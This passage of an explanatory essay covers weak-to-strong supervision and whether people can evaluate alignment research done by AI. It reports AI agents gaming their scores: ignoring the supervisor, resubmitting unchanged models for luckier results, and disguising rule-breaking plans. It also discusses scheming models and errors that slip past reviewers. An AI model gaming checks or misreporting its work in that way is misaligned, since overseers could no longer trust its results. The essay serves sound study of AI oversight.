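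The method finds whatever distinction is most natural to the model, which may not be the one the developer wants. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They told the model only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than guessing at predicting the person's choices. Even a few weak labels from that person might have helped.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why consistent labels can substitute for correct ones. The method favours the sets of labels that are simplest to describe in terms of what the model learned during its original training. This works well if the true labels are the simplest to describe. But a set of common human beliefs can also be consistent and easy to describe, so the method does not rule out a human simulator.

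Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature stands out more than the truth. They gave models a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem and added a character who agreed with one at random, which made several methods less accurate. When the task was to judge the accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Some of these methods used no labels, while others had learned from correct labels on an easy task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger.

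The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind. This is likely in practice, for example when an overseer is looking for rare malicious computer commands among many harmless ones. Mixing in political opinions, which have no correct answer, also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors, and combining label-free methods with training on easy cases, but neither approach reliably solved these problems.

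### Methods found by automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an attempt to have AI systems improve weak-to-strong supervision. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

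Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe several of the agents' methods. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's own guess. Suppose the student thinks response A is better with 80% probability, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule leaves A with a 73% chance of being better:

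(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 31%, and the student should learn to choose B. The supervisor's label therefore gets more weight where it is more likely to be right.

The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the score improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspected they had measured Sonnet's preferences too crudely for the method to correct the supervisor's labels.

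Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entries like this that they found. But the agents could submit their work for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick the version that happened to do best on the test questions. The PGR of 0.97 may therefore overstate how well the method would do on new questions.

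The agents' progress also depended on correct labels that the researchers had kept hidden, because nobody can calculate a PGR without them. As with sandwiching, developers would have to assume that a method chosen on problems people can mark also works on problems they can't. One of the agents' methods did not even carry over from chat to coding.

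## Whether people could judge alignment research done by AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of it has no answer key like the one Anthropic's researchers used to score their agents. Yet several plans for making very capable AI safe would have AI systems do most of this research while people decide which results to trust.

Leike proposed a plan of this kind in 2022. Its first goal is an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which he called a minimum viable product for alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that reaching this goal cannot be harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and is probably much easier.

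*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan might continue. Each generation of AI systems helps people work out how to align the next one and gather evidence that it is safe. If people accept the evidence, they deploy the new system and repeat the process with its help. They delegate more of the work each time, so if they misjudge the research on one generation, they may put an unsafe system to work on the next.

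### Recognising a good proposal

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano says Yudkowsky seems to argue that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. If that argument is right, training the system on people's ratings of those contributions would mostly teach it to be persuasive.

Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. When asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they couldn't have come up with, and that testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. He thought the same was true of philosophy and of ideas about alignment, though he accepted that the evidence there is less objective.

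In an online discussion of Leike's plan, one participant expressed the opposite view in numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that chose a promising proposal at random would be right with probability

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Another participant guessed that the number of promising proposals might fall to 2¹⁵⁰ if Christiano studied each one for five years. The chance of picking a correct one would still be about one in 10¹⁵.

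Christiano objected that the same count applies to human researchers, who still produce some good work because they don't choose proposals at random. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the research to clever people with no scruples. They could easily fool a reviewer who had only a short time. But he expected that if the review were long and well-informed critics pointed out flaws, they would soon find it easier to do good work than to fool the reviewer.

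Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most things people buy are worse than they need to be in ways buyers don't notice. A buyer can check that a desk chair is comfortable by sitting in it. But if the chair holds their head at an awkward angle to the screen, they may not notice a problem until their neck hurts, and may not connect the pain to the chair. Manufacturers have little reason to improve features that buyers overlook.

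Wentworth expected delegated alignment research to have the same weakness, because people don't know which questions to ask about it. One reader replied that popular products often contain clever solutions the buyer never thought of, and that a purchase can be worthwhile without being the best possible. That is a good defence of buying products like chairs, but an overlooked flaw in safety research could do far more damage. Wentworth still thought there was a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most alignment work to AI, though he didn't expect it.

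Christiano and Wentworth could both be partly right, because a task can be much easier to check than to do and still be too hard to check reliably. For example, reading Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was surely easier than writing it, but mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before someone found the mistake.

### How reliable a reviewer has to be

Leike distinguished two versions of the claim that alignment proposals are easier to evaluate than to produce. In the stronger version, people never approve a bad proposal. They may reject many good ones, but this is acceptable because the system can always write more. He thought ordinary RLHF would be enough to train the first useful automated researcher if the stronger version were true, but he considered that version unlikely.

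Avoiding bad approvals is hard when most proposals are bad. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is sound, and that reviewers approve 10% of the sound proposals and 0.1% of the unsound ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, they would approve 100 sound ones and 99 unsound ones, so about half of the proposals they approve would be unsound.

The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was optimistic that this would be enough to supervise even superhuman alignment research, because AI critics could find flaws that people would miss.

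He also pointed out that if evaluating research is no easier than producing it, research by people faces the same problem, because someone who found a good way to align AI would struggle to convince anyone else to use it. Another participant answered that people's proposals may contain honest mistakes, but are less likely than those of a system trained on approval to have been selected for looking right while being wrong.

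### Research that experiments can check

How well people can judge alignment research may depend on the kind of research. Carlsmith divides it by how it can be checked. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Others resemble ordinary science, where researchers have to interpret an experiment but can test their interpretation with another one. He calls both kinds empirical and distinguishes them from *conceptual* research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it.

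Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include describing how an AI system might become dangerous and planning an overall safety strategy. He also includes the original 2018 papers on amplification and debate. The label doesn't depend on how original the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it wasn't conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions.

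Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging empirical alignment research. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, and companies that want AI systems to do those sciences will have to solve many of the same problems. He is more worried about conceptual research, because disagreements in philosophy and about the future can go on indefinitely. He would therefore automate empirical research first and use it to test methods of oversight and study how AI systems work internally. The results could help people decide how far to trust an AI system's conceptual work.

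One commenter thought this separation was too neat, because ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgments. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably give the same two figures. The commenter suspected that the experiment that gave 1 millisecond had instead measured how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells.

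Carlsmith replied that once an AI system suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it. The commenter answered that people can't test the system's report that nothing is missing from a study. An overseer has the same difficulty with an AI critic that finds no flaws. Carlsmith thought companies would face this problem in other sciences too, and he wanted a reason to think it would be worse in alignment research.

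### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give several such reasons. They argue that AI systems doing alignment research could lead people to trust an unsafe system even if those AI systems are not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

Their main concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a harmless model implies about a much more capable one. In most sciences, later results expose errors like this, but people can't safely deploy a dangerous system to find out whether they were wrong about it. Christiano was less pessimistic in his 2022 post. He agreed that people may have to get the first critical deployment right, but thought they could learn a great deal beforehand from experiments on weaker systems.

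Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes made by AI systems doing alignment research to be harder to catch than those made by human researchers. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. AI systems may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

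Even if every study is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose an assessor thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, then reads ten papers that each report a result twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls below 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds would then be 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming would be about 33%.

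Goldman points out that when followers believe whatever their guru says, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right. Agreement among papers by copies of one AI model is especially prone to this problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods such as debate and amplification have no good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another. These methods can still help if they break a hard judgment into easier ones, but it is unclear how often they can do this in alignment research.

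### Automated researchers with a score to improve

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger trial of AI systems doing alignment research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The trial used ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

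For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, and each proposal got about half an hour of training. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which ran from 0 to 1. The researchers measured progress on each benchmark as

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 45%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

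The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models too. The researchers compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven problems that those ideas addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the human participants couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

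This is strong evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research, but people had to judge very little of it. They chose the benchmarks in advance, and the scores showed which methods worked. Chen and colleagues deliberately picked problems that could be scored this way. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents were improving a number, and most of the dispute is about research with no such number.

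When the agents worked on only one benchmark for a problem, their improvements did not carry over to others. Using several benchmarks helped, which somewhat eases the concern raised by Wentworth's desk chair example. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or have been too rare in weaker models to measure.

The researchers also found that agents had cheated in their work on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent had imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating affected the methods the researchers reported. But the researchers relied on AI models to detect cheating, including another copy of Opus 4.8, so the count leaves out any that those models missed.

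In an early test of having one generation of AI align the next, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version trained on its data scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of ability and Opus 4.8 scored 158, so the result provides little evidence about larger capability gaps.

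### Two papers that experts rejected

Another trial that summer used no benchmarks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers that were not yet public, and asked each paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is fairly close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character.

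The agent again used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. It did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, but the reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On the second question, the agent tested a few possible signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

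The experts were confident in their verdicts, as Christiano would expect. But they had already spent months on the same questions and were better than the agent at answering them, so their position was that of the experts in a sandwiching experiment, not the non-experts. The papers also had obvious faults, including dense writing and more pages than the conference allowed. So the study shows that experts can recognise poor research on a subject they know well, but not whether they could recognise good research that they couldn't have done, or catch a subtle mistake in research that looked good.

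Both reviewers were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the reviewers, and they released the reviews so that others could check them.

The AI reviewers did fairly well. A second agent, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the experts later found. This supports Leike's hope that AI critics can help people evaluate research. However, the agent listed the most serious faults among many minor ones and was usually milder than the experts. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. With only two papers, both bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

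Some review scores also seem to be weak evidence of a paper's quality. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that 39 papers written by Claude Code, an AI programming agent, averaged 5.45 on a score called SAR. Human papers that a leading AI conference had accepted averaged 5.59, and those it had rejected averaged 5.34. The agent's papers scored about as well as people's, but the score barely separates accepted human papers from rejected ones.

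Human reviewers also disagree about ordinary research. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Most of these reviewers had far less time than the researchers who examined the AI papers. But if an AI system produced thousands of papers, reviewers with similarly little time, or other AI systems, would have to judge them.

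### Stronger researchers, harder judgments

Newer models might well write better papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that trials like the one by Kirgis and colleagues become outdated quickly. On a set of 70 tasks from scientific work, such as analysing data and fitting models, Opus 4.8 scored 10% while GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. None of these tasks involves deciding whether a research question has been answered, which the agent in that trial did worst. Still, experts may not keep finding AI research so easy to reject.

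Better papers would be harder for the experts to judge. The same paper describes cases in which human reviewers found invented or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had already passed automated review. Reviewers may catch fewer of these claims as the research moves further beyond what they could do themselves.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments closer to the disputed case. One is a sandwiching experiment in which the task is to judge research. In another, one team would have an AI system hide errors in research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. The errors the second team missed would show which kinds of mistake are most likely to survive review.
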